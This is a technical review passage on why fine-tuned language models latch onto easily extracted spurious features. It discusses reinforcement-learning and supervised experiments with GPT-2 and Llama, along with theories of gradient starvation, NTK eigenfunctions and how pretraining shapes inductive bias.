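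In the whitespace task, the model is rewarded for positive text if the first 11 tokens of the prompt contain an even number of spaces and for negative text if they contain an odd number, whether or not the prompt opens with a hyphen. Cruz and colleagues designed this task so that the target feature would be practically impossible to extract. The last task in the table swaps the two features, so the hyphen determines the reward and the even number of spaces is the spurious feature.

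The two symbol tasks differ only in the order of the symbols when both are present. This difference alone reduced the target's description length from 127 to 107.

### Results without counterexamples

With $p = 0$, the reward does not distinguish the target from the spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues found that the average reward on s-only and t-only prompts rose with the MDL ratio. In the three tasks where the target was easier to extract, the policy earned a high reward on s-only prompts even though training included none. In the other three tasks, it needed counterexamples in training to do so.

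A high reward on s-only prompts does not prove that the policy follows the target, because other policies produce it too:

| What makes the policy write positive text | Both | Neither | s-only | t-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target feature | High | High | High | High |
| The spurious feature | High | High | Low | Low |
| The two features together | High | High | High | Low |
| Either feature | High | High | Low | High |
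| Nothing (always negative) | Low | High | High | Low |

Only a high reward in all four columns shows that the policy learned the target rule. The clearest case at $p = 0$ is the opening-hyphen task, where the policy also did well on t-only prompts. The two symbol tasks are less clear because a policy that reacts to the dollar and hash signs as a unit would pass the s-only test but fail the t-only test.

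The whitespace and hyphen tasks are also more closely related than they appear in the table of features, because they have the same training data at $p = 0$. In both tasks, each training prompt either opens with a hyphen and has an even number of spaces, or has no hyphen and an odd number. The policy earns reward for positive text on the first kind of prompt and for negative text on the second. The tasks differ only in which feature the researchers treat as the target when they test the policy, so a policy that follows the hyphen must pass the hyphen test and fail the whitespace test.

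This pair shows that GPT-2 used the hyphen and ignored the spaces, as the hypothesis predicts. But the pair is effectively a single observation, and it provides both the lowest and the highest ratio in the set.

### How much evidence changed the policy

As the share $p$ of s-only prompts grew, the policy generally earned more on s-only tests. To earn a high reward, it needed $p = 0.01$ on the film-or-movie task, 0.05 on the score task, and 0.5 on the whitespace task. At $p = 0.01$, only about 500 of the 51,200 continuations the model wrote in training would have followed the phrase "A movie review:".

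The order fits the hypothesis, because the tasks with lower ratios needed more counterexamples. But the ratios for film-or-movie (0.65) and score (0.57) each have a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated probes, so their ranges overlap. The measurements don't firmly establish which of the two targets is relatively easier, so they can't explain the fivefold difference in how many counterexamples the two tasks needed.

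The whitespace result is more doubtful because the reward on "both" prompts fell sharply at high $p$. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to act as if the target feature were never present and wrote negative text whatever the prompt. As the last row of the table above shows, such a policy earns a high reward on s-only prompts without detecting the number of spaces. The figure of 0.5 therefore probably marks the point where the policy stopped responding to the prompt rather than where it learned the target.

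A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the policy can detect the hyphen but not the target feature, the number of spaces. Positive text is correct for a share $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of the training prompts with a hyphen, which falls below one half once $p$ exceeds one third. Above that point, the policy does best by always writing negative text, whether or not there is a hyphen. At $p = 0.5$, always writing negative text is right on 75% of the training prompts, while following the hyphen is right on 50%.

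Without the whitespace threshold, the main support for a joint effect of extractability and evidence is that easy targets needed no counterexamples, while the film-or-movie and score targets needed some.

### How the results differ from supervised fine-tuning

Cruz and colleagues point out that the drop on "both" prompts was much larger than any in the supervised experiments and suggest that RL may be less likely to reach the best policy. When Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with supervision, its errors on "both" sentences stayed below 1% at every s-only rate.

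But the two experiments used different features, and the calculation above applies to both classifiers and RL policies. A classifier that cannot detect the target should also answer "no" to everything once most examples with the spurious feature are negative. In the supervised study, the GloVe network, which could not learn many of the target features, had error rates up to about 60% on "both" sentences. RoBERTa's reached about 30% even though it eventually learned every pair, so difficulty detecting the target cannot be the only cause. Still, some of the apparent difference between supervised learning and RL may come from including a target that GPT-2 could hardly detect.

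Adding s-only prompts also raised the reward on t-only prompts in the score task, but not in most of the others. This suggests that the policy in the score task had learned to follow the score itself. Cruz and colleagues think this task may be special because each of its features corresponds to particular tokens in particular places. In the other tasks, the policy may have treated "both", "neither" and "s-only" prompts as three separate cases and had no rule for t-only prompts. Supervised networks have this problem too, as the number-sequence experiments showed, so the two kinds of training differ at most in degree here.

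The closest thing to a matched comparison is an RL version of those number-sequence experiments. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) with about 15 million parameters to continue a prompt of ten digits with five more. If the prompt had the target feature, the model received a quarter of the full reward for each neighbouring pair of digits in increasing order. Otherwise, it received the same amount for each decreasing pair. The spurious feature was again the presence of a 2.

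| Target feature | MDL ratio, supervised | MDL ratio, RL |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 1.259 | 1.01 |
| Begins with a repeated symbol | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| First symbol equals last | 0.001 | 0.29 |

Both methods did better when the target was easier to extract. For "contains a 1", the RL policy earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward at an s-only rate of 10%. For "first symbol equals last", it did poorly on s-only and t-only prompts at that rate and needed substantially more evidence. The reward on "both" and "neither" prompts varied more than in the supervised experiments, and the policy did worse on t-only prompts when the target was hard to extract. Performance on "both" prompts again dropped at high $p$ for targets with low ratios.

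The supervised network needed an s-only rate of 0.1% for "contains a 1", but the two experiments differ too much to show that RL needs a hundred times as much evidence. The supervised network was an LSTM that only had to classify sequences, while the RL network was a transformer that saw only ten digits and also had to learn to write them in order. The smaller vocabulary probably explains why the ratios are much less extreme, since a network can learn equality between ten digits as ten separate cases.

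The two groups' results show that fine-tuning with correct labels and fine-tuning with rewards share a tendency, but not whether it is stronger in one of them. A clean test would train the same pretrained model on the same prompts with each method, which neither group did.

### Toxicity and a larger GPT-2

Cruz and colleagues ran four more tasks in a setup based on toxicity instead of sentiment. Three reused the whitespace, score and hyphen features, with the word "prompt" in place of "review" in the score task. In the fourth, the target was a space at the start of the prompt and the spurious feature was a full stop. The prompts and continuations were half as long as in the sentiment tasks. The ratios ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, and the reward at $p = 0$ again rose with the ratio.

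They also repeated the sentiment tasks with gpt2-large, which has about six times as many parameters as the basic model, and saw the same trend. They didn't have the hardware to measure description lengths in the larger model, so they used the values from the smaller one. Extractability depends on the model as well as the feature, so those values may not hold for gpt2-large. The order of the tasks at the extremes is probably the same, since counting spaces should be harder than spotting a hyphen for either model. The order in the middle is less certain, and a modest change in gpt2-large's description lengths could reverse the score and film-or-movie tasks. The experiment shows that description lengths from a small model can help predict what a larger model in the same family learns, but it doesn't measure how extractable the features are in the larger model.

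### How much weight the result can bear

Cruz and colleagues report "statistically significant correlations" and plot fitted curves with 95% confidence bands. But they give no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot compare the strength of the relationship with the supervised results.

The small number of tasks limits what a correlation can establish. With six tasks, Spearman's correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided). If the two mirrored tasks count as one, leaving five, the correlation would have to be perfect. With only the four toxicity tasks, even a perfect correlation would not be significant. The researchers could have reached significance by counting repeated runs of a task as separate data points, but those runs share the same two features, so they add little evidence about features in general. The direction of the effect looks credible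 because it recurs across setups, but its size is unknown.

Their treatment of failed runs could distort the averages. They discarded runs in which the policy did not earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because RL had not converged to a good policy. They reasonably argue that developers do the same in practice. But this rule removes a policy that always writes positive text and keeps one that always writes negative text, even though both ignore the prompt. A policy that always writes negative text does well on s-only tests and badly on t-only tests.

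If runs failed more often on hard targets, the rule would raise the s-only averages for those tasks, making the extractability effect look weaker, and lower their t-only averages, making it look stronger. The paper gives no count of discarded runs, so the size of either distortion is uncertain, and the finding is best read as applying only to runs that passed this filter.

Each task also contains only one spurious feature. Real prompts contain many, and a model that abandons one shortcut might adopt another that the counterexamples don't rule out. BERT could have done this on MNLI by relying on the word "not". The amounts of evidence that were enough for GPT-2 may therefore be too small for ordinary training data. That would make the thresholds a poor guide for developers, though it would not be evidence against the extractability hypothesis.

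The experiments make it more likely than not that the bias carries over to RL, at least in a small model with simple features in the prompt. They give much weaker support for a precise relationship between the ratio and the amount of evidence needed.

### Later tests on larger models

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) later compared fine-tuning methods on much larger models, though they did not measure extractability. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, they trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and two methods that learn from judgements of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from single answers marked as good or bad.

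Both methods used a fixed set of answers, so the models did not generate and score their own text during training, as they would in PPO. The study is therefore better evidence about preference training than about RL as Cruz and colleagues use the term.

Shuieh and colleagues planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, for example, correct answers to questions about a document always included a date, whether or not the question called for one. These are the average accuracies of the three models on broader test questions, with 10% and then 90% of the training data affected:

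| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
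| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: the chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The preference methods did better than SFT at maths but worse on documents. The planted words and dates had almost no effect on accuracy under any method. The largest drop came when most of the chosen answers were "no answer", a pattern that SFT trains the model to imitate directly. Accuracy on two of the three instruction-following datasets was close to zero for most models and methods, so we can learn little from them.

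Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model used a cue, so the stable scores for words and dates don't rule out a bias towards easy features, even though common words are among the easiest features to extract. A model could start adding needless dates to its answers and still get the answers right. The s-only tests with GPT-2 avoid this problem because a model that follows the spurious feature in those tests always produces the wrong sentiment.

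Another possible explanation for the apparent robustness of DPO and KTO is that they changed the models less than SFT did. SFT used three passes through the data with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00002, whereas DPO and KTO each used one pass, with learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. DPO's accuracy on documents stayed between 28% and 31% in all eight conditions, as one would expect if training had changed the models very little. Comparing the models' accuracy before and after training with each method would help to settle this.

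Theory also gives a reason to expect shortcuts from preference training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, DPO relies on a spurious feature if that feature tends to differ between winning and losing responses or correlates with a feature that matters. Both conditions depend on the source of the comparisons, so collecting more from the same source does not remove the reliance.

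This supports measuring evidence as a share of the data rather than as a count. It fits less well with Marty and colleagues' compression account, in which a larger dataset eventually favours the more accurate rule, though the two analyses assume different learners. The simplified policy receives its features ready-made, so extractability does not affect it.

### Moving a model towards unlikely functions

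*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of inductive bias, the sort of curve a model expects. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for its value at a new input. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A setting called the kernel controls how smooth the functions tend to be. To infer a model's bias, the researchers calculated how probable its predictions would be under different kernels. For functions of one variable, the predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest.

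They then fine-tuned models on functions from the smoothest kernel, using either SFT or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is an RL algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Predictions closer to the true value received higher rewards. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. A less negative number means a better match.

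| Test functions | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, as in training | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

SFT and GRPO both moved the model towards smooth functions on the kind of data it had trained on. On rough functions, SFT moved it away from smooth functions, while GRPO had much the same effect as before. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT overfitted to its training functions and that RL produced a more general change.

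The researchers discuss a known flaw in the measure. Rough kernels allow a wider range of outcomes, so almost any prediction looks more probable under them. Even predictions from a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel looked more probable under the rough one. After the researchers corrected for this, the untrained models' predictions sometimes looked more probable under smoother kernels, which casts doubt on the claim that the models began with a bias towards roughness.

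Comparing the same kernel before and after training avoids most of this problem, but a rise in the predictions' probability could still come from greater accuracy rather than a change in bias. When the researchers trained a Llama model, its predictions became more probable under every kernel, probably because they had become less noisy.

The study does not contradict the extractability hypothesis, even though the models moved towards functions that had seemed unlikely for them. The hypothesis mainly concerns what happens when the data fit two rules about equally well, whereas here all of the training data came from smooth functions and so gave plenty of evidence for the new behaviour. Akata and colleagues also did not measure extractability, and it isn't obvious how to define it for the smoothness of a function that a model must infer from examples.

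The contrast between SFT and GRPO agrees with other work. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that, among the many solutions to a new task, RL on a model's own outputs favours those close to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. They measured distance by how much the model's output probabilities change. RL may therefore have a second bias, towards outputs the model already tends to produce, which is distinct from a bias towards easily detected input features (see the later discussion of strategies).

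RL does not always increase reliance on shortcuts. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) examines reasoning models during RL with verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer is correct. In models that had already been through SFT, reliance on spurious features fell from 39% to around 17% over 2,000 steps. Such rewards penalise any shortcut that leads to wrong answers, so the fall is roughly what the evidence hypothesis predicts.

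Both forms of fine-tuning also seem to mostly use features the model already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the features of a base model with those of its SFT and RL versions, using a sparse crosscoder, a tool that finds features in two models at once. After either kind of training, the model shared most of its features with the base model. The rarer features specific to one model followed very different patterns for SFT and RL. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects among features from pretraining, but it doesn't explain why training would select the ones that are easier to extract.

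## Why would training settle on the easier feature?

Both kinds of fine-tuning use gradient descent, which may explain the bias. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. If a network represents a feature strongly, changing the weight attached to that feature affects the output more, so that weight changes faster. The loss may then be close to zero before a weakly represented feature has contributed much.

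### A model with two features

An invented model, small enough to solve by hand, shows how this could work. Its output is

$$f = a_s w_s\, s + a_t w_t\, t$$

where $s$ and $t$ equal 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$ are fixed, and represent what pretraining left behind. Fine-tuning changes only the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$, which start at zero. The correct answer is 1 when the target feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the loss is half the average squared error.

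Suppose first that the two features always occur together. On a prompt with both, the error is $1-f$. Gradient descent raises $w_s$ in proportion to $a_s(1-f)$ and $w_t$ in proportion to $a_t(1-f)$, so the weights stay in the ratio $a_s : a_t$. Each feature contributes its weight times its strength, so the contributions are in the ratio $a_s^2 : a_t^2$. If the spurious feature is three times as strong, it supplies 90% of the output. The trained model then outputs 0.9 on an *s*-only prompt, where the right answer is 0, even though both features predicted the training labels equally well.

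These strengths correspond loosely to description lengths. When the model learns one feature from direct labels, its error shrinks at a rate proportional to $a^2$, where $a$ is the feature's strength. The number of examples it needs in a single pass is therefore proportional to $1/a^2$, as is the MDL, very roughly. A strength ratio of 3:1 would give a relative extractability of about 0.11.

Now let *s*-only examples make up a small share $p$ of the training set, with the rest split equally between "both" and "neither". Only one solution fits perfectly, and it ignores *s*. The strengths no longer affect which solution training reaches, but they still affect how long it takes.

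The model first fits the "both" prompts with the same 90/10 split as before. The s-only prompts then push the contribution of *s* down, which opens a gap on the "both" prompts. Gradient descent closes most of that gap by pushing *s* straight back up, because *s* responds faster. Only the small part of the correction that goes to *t* is lasting progress. If $R = a_s^2/(a_s^2+a_t^2)$ is the initial share of *s*, then for small $p$ its contribution after training time $T$ (steps multiplied by the learning rate) is about

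$$R\, e^{-R\,p\,a_t^2\,T}$$

When *s* is much stronger than *t*, $R$ is close to 1 and the speed of the correction is roughly $p\,a_t^2$.

Both hypotheses follow from this expression if an output above 0.5 counts as a "yes". When *s* is weaker than *t*, $R$ is below 0.5 and the model gets s-only prompts right without any counterexamples. When *s* is stronger, the model needs an s-only rate of about

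$$p \approx \frac{\ln(2R)}{R\,a_t^2\,T}$$

This threshold rises as *s* gets stronger or *t* gets weaker, which is the extractability hypothesis. For fixed strengths, more evidence brings the switch sooner, which is the evidence hypothesis. Solving the equations without the small-$p$ approximation gives these times:

| $a_s$ | $a_t$ | s-only rate | Time until the model gets s-only prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
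| 1 | 3 | 0% | Never gets them wrong |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | Never gets them right |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 650 |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 65 |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1% | 270 |

In the fourth row, the average loss has fallen by about 98% after one unit of time. A developer who stopped there would have a model that looks finished but still follows the shortcut, and it would switch only after training for 65 times as long.

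The model also predicts that once *s* dominates, making it stronger hardly matters. Raising $a_s$ from 3 to 30 in the fourth row only lengthens the wait from 65 to 69. This fits poorly with the supervised experiments, where the spurious feature's description length was the better predictor for most of the models that Lovering and colleagues tested. The narrow range of their targets may be the reason, but it would be unwise to treat the formula as more than an illustration.

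Limited training time also appears in the theory of real classifiers. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study deliberately easy tasks, in which the true feature always determines the label and the spurious feature takes only two values. They show that linear classifiers can still come to rely on the spurious feature, and trace this to statistical and geometric imbalances in the data.

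Longer training does not always solve the problem. Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued "background colour" to images of handwritten digits. They then tested the max-margin classifier, the solution that gradient descent approaches after unlimited training, on images with the colours reversed. Its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between colour and label in the training data rose.

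### Gradient starvation

The two-feature model uses squared error, whereas classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the log loss from the discussion of description length. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the output in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to wrong answers. The push is 0.5 when the right answer has a probability of 0.5, and 0.01, or 50 times smaller, when it has a probability of 0.99. So if an easy feature makes the model confident in the right answer, the other features in that example lose nearly all of their training signal.

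*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. In their simplest demonstration, only a curved boundary can separate two classes of points on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learns this boundary and uses both coordinates. The researchers then shift the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. The network now uses only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

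Their theorem gives conditions for this. A "feature" here is a direction in the space of the network's gradients, and its strength is the corresponding singular value, which measures how much the training examples vary along that direction. Let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to the weaker of two features at the end of training, and $s_1$ the strength of the stronger one. The theorem says that

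$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0$$

Making the strong feature stronger therefore reduces the network's final use of the weak one, rather than just delaying it. The proof assumes two classes, two features that overlap slightly across examples, cross-entropy loss with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and a network so wide that its output is effectively linear in its weights. The nonlinearity in this theory comes from the loss, not the network.

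The result is in some ways stronger than the two-feature model, in which enough training always removes the shortcut if there are counterexamples. But it is harder to connect to a property such as "contains the word *review*", because the directions in the theorem depend on both the network and the training data and need not match any property a person would name. A direction can also be strong either because the network detects it easily or because it occurs often and correlates with the label.

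### When easy beats reliable

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated those two reasons in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call the first availability, which is close to extractability, and the second predictivity, or how often the feature indicates the right label. For each example, they generated two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature gave the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was usually less reliable. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. In other runs, they made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a network had to undo.

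Both features carry some information, so even an ideal classifier should use the shortcut a little. The researchers therefore measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the other feature and right 85% of the time, deeper networks over-relied on it more than shallow ones.

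The same thing happened with image models. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, had to sort images that contained a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly indicated the label. It favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more reliable. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings. The researchers changed availability directly instead of only measuring it, but they did so in image models, not language models.

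Linear networks were nearly unbiased, which seems to contradict the two-feature model. The difference probably comes from the data. Each hidden feature gives the wrong label in at least 10% of examples, so the two often disagree, and the data determine a single best way to combine them. With enough training, a linear network approaches that combination regardless of the features' strengths, just as the two-feature model eventually ignores *s* when $p$ is above zero. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer remained biased even on this data.

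Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but their proof concerns a different quantity, the change in the learned function's shape when the strengths change, after the function is rescaled to a fixed size. The linear network they analyse can use only one pattern, so the function's shape cannot change. The formula for that pattern still weights each hidden feature by its strength squared, as the two-feature model does.

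For networks with ReLU units (the most common nonlinearity), the direction of the bias depends on the sign of

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where $a$ is a feature's strength and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.28 and 1.04. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the less reliable feature wins once it is about 24% stronger. If the shortcut were right only 60% of the time, it would have to be about five times as strong. These are only rough guides, because the proof assumes that examples of each class lie close together and replaces the network's true kernel with a simpler curve. The difference also first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias and not a useful estimate of its size.

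### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes learning speed more generally, by measuring how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so we can split the network's learning into independent patterns of outputs over the training set, called eigenfunctions. With squared error, the fraction of the $i$-th pattern still unlearned after time $T$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i T}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has nine times the eigenvalue of another, the network learns it nine times as fast.

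Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network whose training examples form clusters, such as waterbirds photographed over water and waterbirds photographed over land. When a shortcut usually agrees with the label, most of the data is in clusters that fit the shortcut. Patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

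Speed alone would not explain why a network keeps relying on the shortcut after training has finished. For this, Lim and colleagues calculate the weight that the fully trained network gives to each cluster's direction. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and lie at distance 1 from the origin, the size of this weight is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average spread within clusters. Suppose that one cluster holds 95% of the data and another holds 5%. With no spread, both weights are 1 and the imbalance has no lasting effect. With a spread of 0.25, the weights are 0.79 and 0.17. Noise within the clusters therefore makes the preference for the common pattern permanent, even in a linear network with unlimited training.

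Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy for gradient starvation called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so that the network cannot become extremely confident through one feature. In their equations, the penalty removes the coupling between features. However, Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network, a very strong penalty only produces the same decision boundary as training with squared error, which is still biased towards the shortcut. Overconfidence under cross-entropy is therefore probably one of several causes of shortcut learning.

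They also measure availability in real networks, as the degree to which a proposed set of labels lines up with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on photographs of birds and of faces. But the researchers found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so they had already selected labels that its predictions tended to follow. A cleaner result comes from handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, where the availability of the patch label rose as the patch grew from 1 pixel to 49.

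Availability in this sense is related to MDL, but it depends on how often each pattern occurs in the fine-tuning data, whereas researchers measure MDL on separate, balanced examples to keep extractability apart from evidence. The eigenvalue of a common cluster close to the origin may also be small even when the cluster strongly affects the final boundary, so Lim and colleagues restrict their claims to clusters at similar distances from the origin.

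### How pretraining could set the strengths

None of these accounts explains where the strengths come from. The extractability hypothesis requires that pretraining create them. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive exactly how this happens in a very simple network.

Their diagonal linear network has a separate path for each input dimension. Each path multiplies its input by a first-layer weight and an output weight, and the product of the two weights is the dimension's coefficient $\beta_d$. (Each dimension has two such paths, one for positive and one for negative coefficients.) The researchers first train the network on a pretraining task. They then reset the output weights to a fixed size and keep the first-layer weights, adjusting them slightly to set the network's output back to zero. Finally, they train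 the whole network on a new task until it fits perfectly.

When many solutions fit the new task, their Theorem 4.1 identifies the one that training finds. It is the solution that minimises a total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_k(z) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\,2z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(2z/\sqrt{k}\right) + \sqrt{k} - \sqrt{k+4z^2}\,\right]$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = \gamma^2 + 2(1+\lambda)\left(c+\sqrt{c^2+\hat\beta_d^2}\right)$$

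Here $\hat\beta_d$ is the dimension's coefficient after pretraining, and $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 and compares the two layers before pretraining; it is negative when the output layer is larger. The size of the reset output weights is $\gamma$. A larger pretrained coefficient increases $k$, which reduces the penalty, so fine-tuning is biased towards solutions that use dimensions the network already used in pretraining.

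When $c = 0.001$, $\lambda = \gamma = 0$ and fine-tuning needs a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 0.233 if pretraining also gave the dimension a coefficient of 1 ($\sqrt{k} \approx 2.002$). If pretraining did not use the dimension ($\sqrt{k} = 0.004$), the penalty is 2.955, nearly 13 times as high.

The effect on two features that always occur together is more extreme than this comparison suggests. If their coefficients must add up to 1, minimising the total penalty makes each coefficient proportional to its $\sqrt{k}$. The used dimension therefore gets about 500 times the coefficient of the unused one and supplies 99.8% of the output. When $\gamma$ is zero, $\sqrt{k}$ is twice the square of the first-layer weight at the start of fine-tuning. The split then follows the same $a_s^2 : a_t^2$ rule as before, but pretraining now sets the strengths, which are about 1 for the used dimension and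 0.045 for the unused one.

### When pretraining stops mattering

The preference depends on the starting weights, and it can disappear. With $\lambda = 0$ and the same two dimensions, the formula gives:

| $c$ | $\gamma$ | $\sqrt{k}$, used | $\sqrt{k}$, unused | Split between used and unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2.002 | 0.004 | 500 : 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.002 | 1.004 | 3 : 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 102.0 | 100.0 | 1.02 : 1 |
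| 1 | 0 | 4.83 | 4 | 1.2 : 1 |

Large output weights at the start of fine-tuning make every dimension easy to use, so the differences pretraining created between them no longer matter. Large weights before pretraining have a similar effect, because what the network learns during pretraining is small compared with what it started with.

Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes, which differ in whether fine-tuning favours dimensions from pretraining and whether it favours solutions that use only a few dimensions. They call a regime "rich" if fine-tuning favours solutions that use few dimensions and "lazy" if it does not.

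| Regime | What fine-tuning prefers | Example of when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few dimensions, old or new | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Old dimensions, with no preference for using few | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1, $\gamma$ near 0 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Small coefficients spread over all dimensions | Very large $c$ or $\gamma$ |
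| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few dimensions, preferably old ones | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ |

The two preferences compete, and no setting of the starting weights gives both at full strength. Reusing old dimensions helps if the new task needs all of them, while a mixture is better if the task needs only a small subset.

In the first regime, as $\lambda$ approaches −1, the relative difference between the two penalties slowly vanishes, so pretraining hardly affects the choice of feature in most tasks. But if two features are exactly tied in the training data and $\gamma$ is zero, the split in the formula stays at 500:1, because $\lambda$ multiplies both values of $\sqrt{k}$ equally. A preference from pretraining could therefore decide between the features at $p = 0$, yet be overridden by a small difference in the data.

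The theorem describes the end of training, when the network fits every example, so it does not explain why some shortcuts need more evidence than others. In the two-feature task, a single s-only example would be enough to force the contribution of *s* to zero. The amount of evidence matters only if training stops early, if the labels or inputs are noisy, or if some other limit prevents a perfect fit. The two hypotheses may well have partly different causes, with the strengths from pretraining determining which feature the network uses when both fit the data, and limited training time determining how much evidence it needs to drop a shortcut.

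### From simple networks to transformers

In a diagonal linear network, each input dimension is already a feature. A transformer has to compute a feature such as "the score is high" from several tokens over many layers, and its features overlap in the same representations. Being used in pretraining is also different from being easy to extract. The presence of the word "review" should be both, since predicting the next word surely requires a model to represent the preceding words, but a model might have an easily extracted feature that contributed little to its predictions.

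Anguita and colleagues tested some of the theory's predictions in larger networks. They pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned it to distinguish two others, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. Accuracy improved when they made the early layers' starting weights smaller than usual and fell when they scaled up all of the weights, as the theory predicts. The ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. They also pretrained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic with remainders, and smaller starting weights in its embedding layer generally helped it learn related tasks.

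These tests show that the scale of the starting weights affects how well networks transfer what they have learned. They do not show that a transformer comes to rely on a previously used feature over an unused one that fits equally well, because none of the tasks could be solved with either of two such features. The researchers also did not control how many features the tasks shared. The theory gives a plausible mechanism for the results with BERT and GPT-2, and shows that such a bias can arise from gradient descent without any explicit preference for simplicity. It does not let us predict how strong the bias should be in a given language model, or tell which of the four regimes the model is in.

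### What changes under reinforcement learning

In RL, the model's own samples supply the training signal, so the supervised theories do not carry over directly. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses the kernel approach to work out how one update affects the model's other outputs. For a sampled response, the push on each token's score is proportional to

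$$\hat r\,(e_y - \pi)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward (minus a penalty for moving away from the original model), $\pi$ is the model's current probabilities for the next token, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The kernel then determines how far this push spreads to other prompts.

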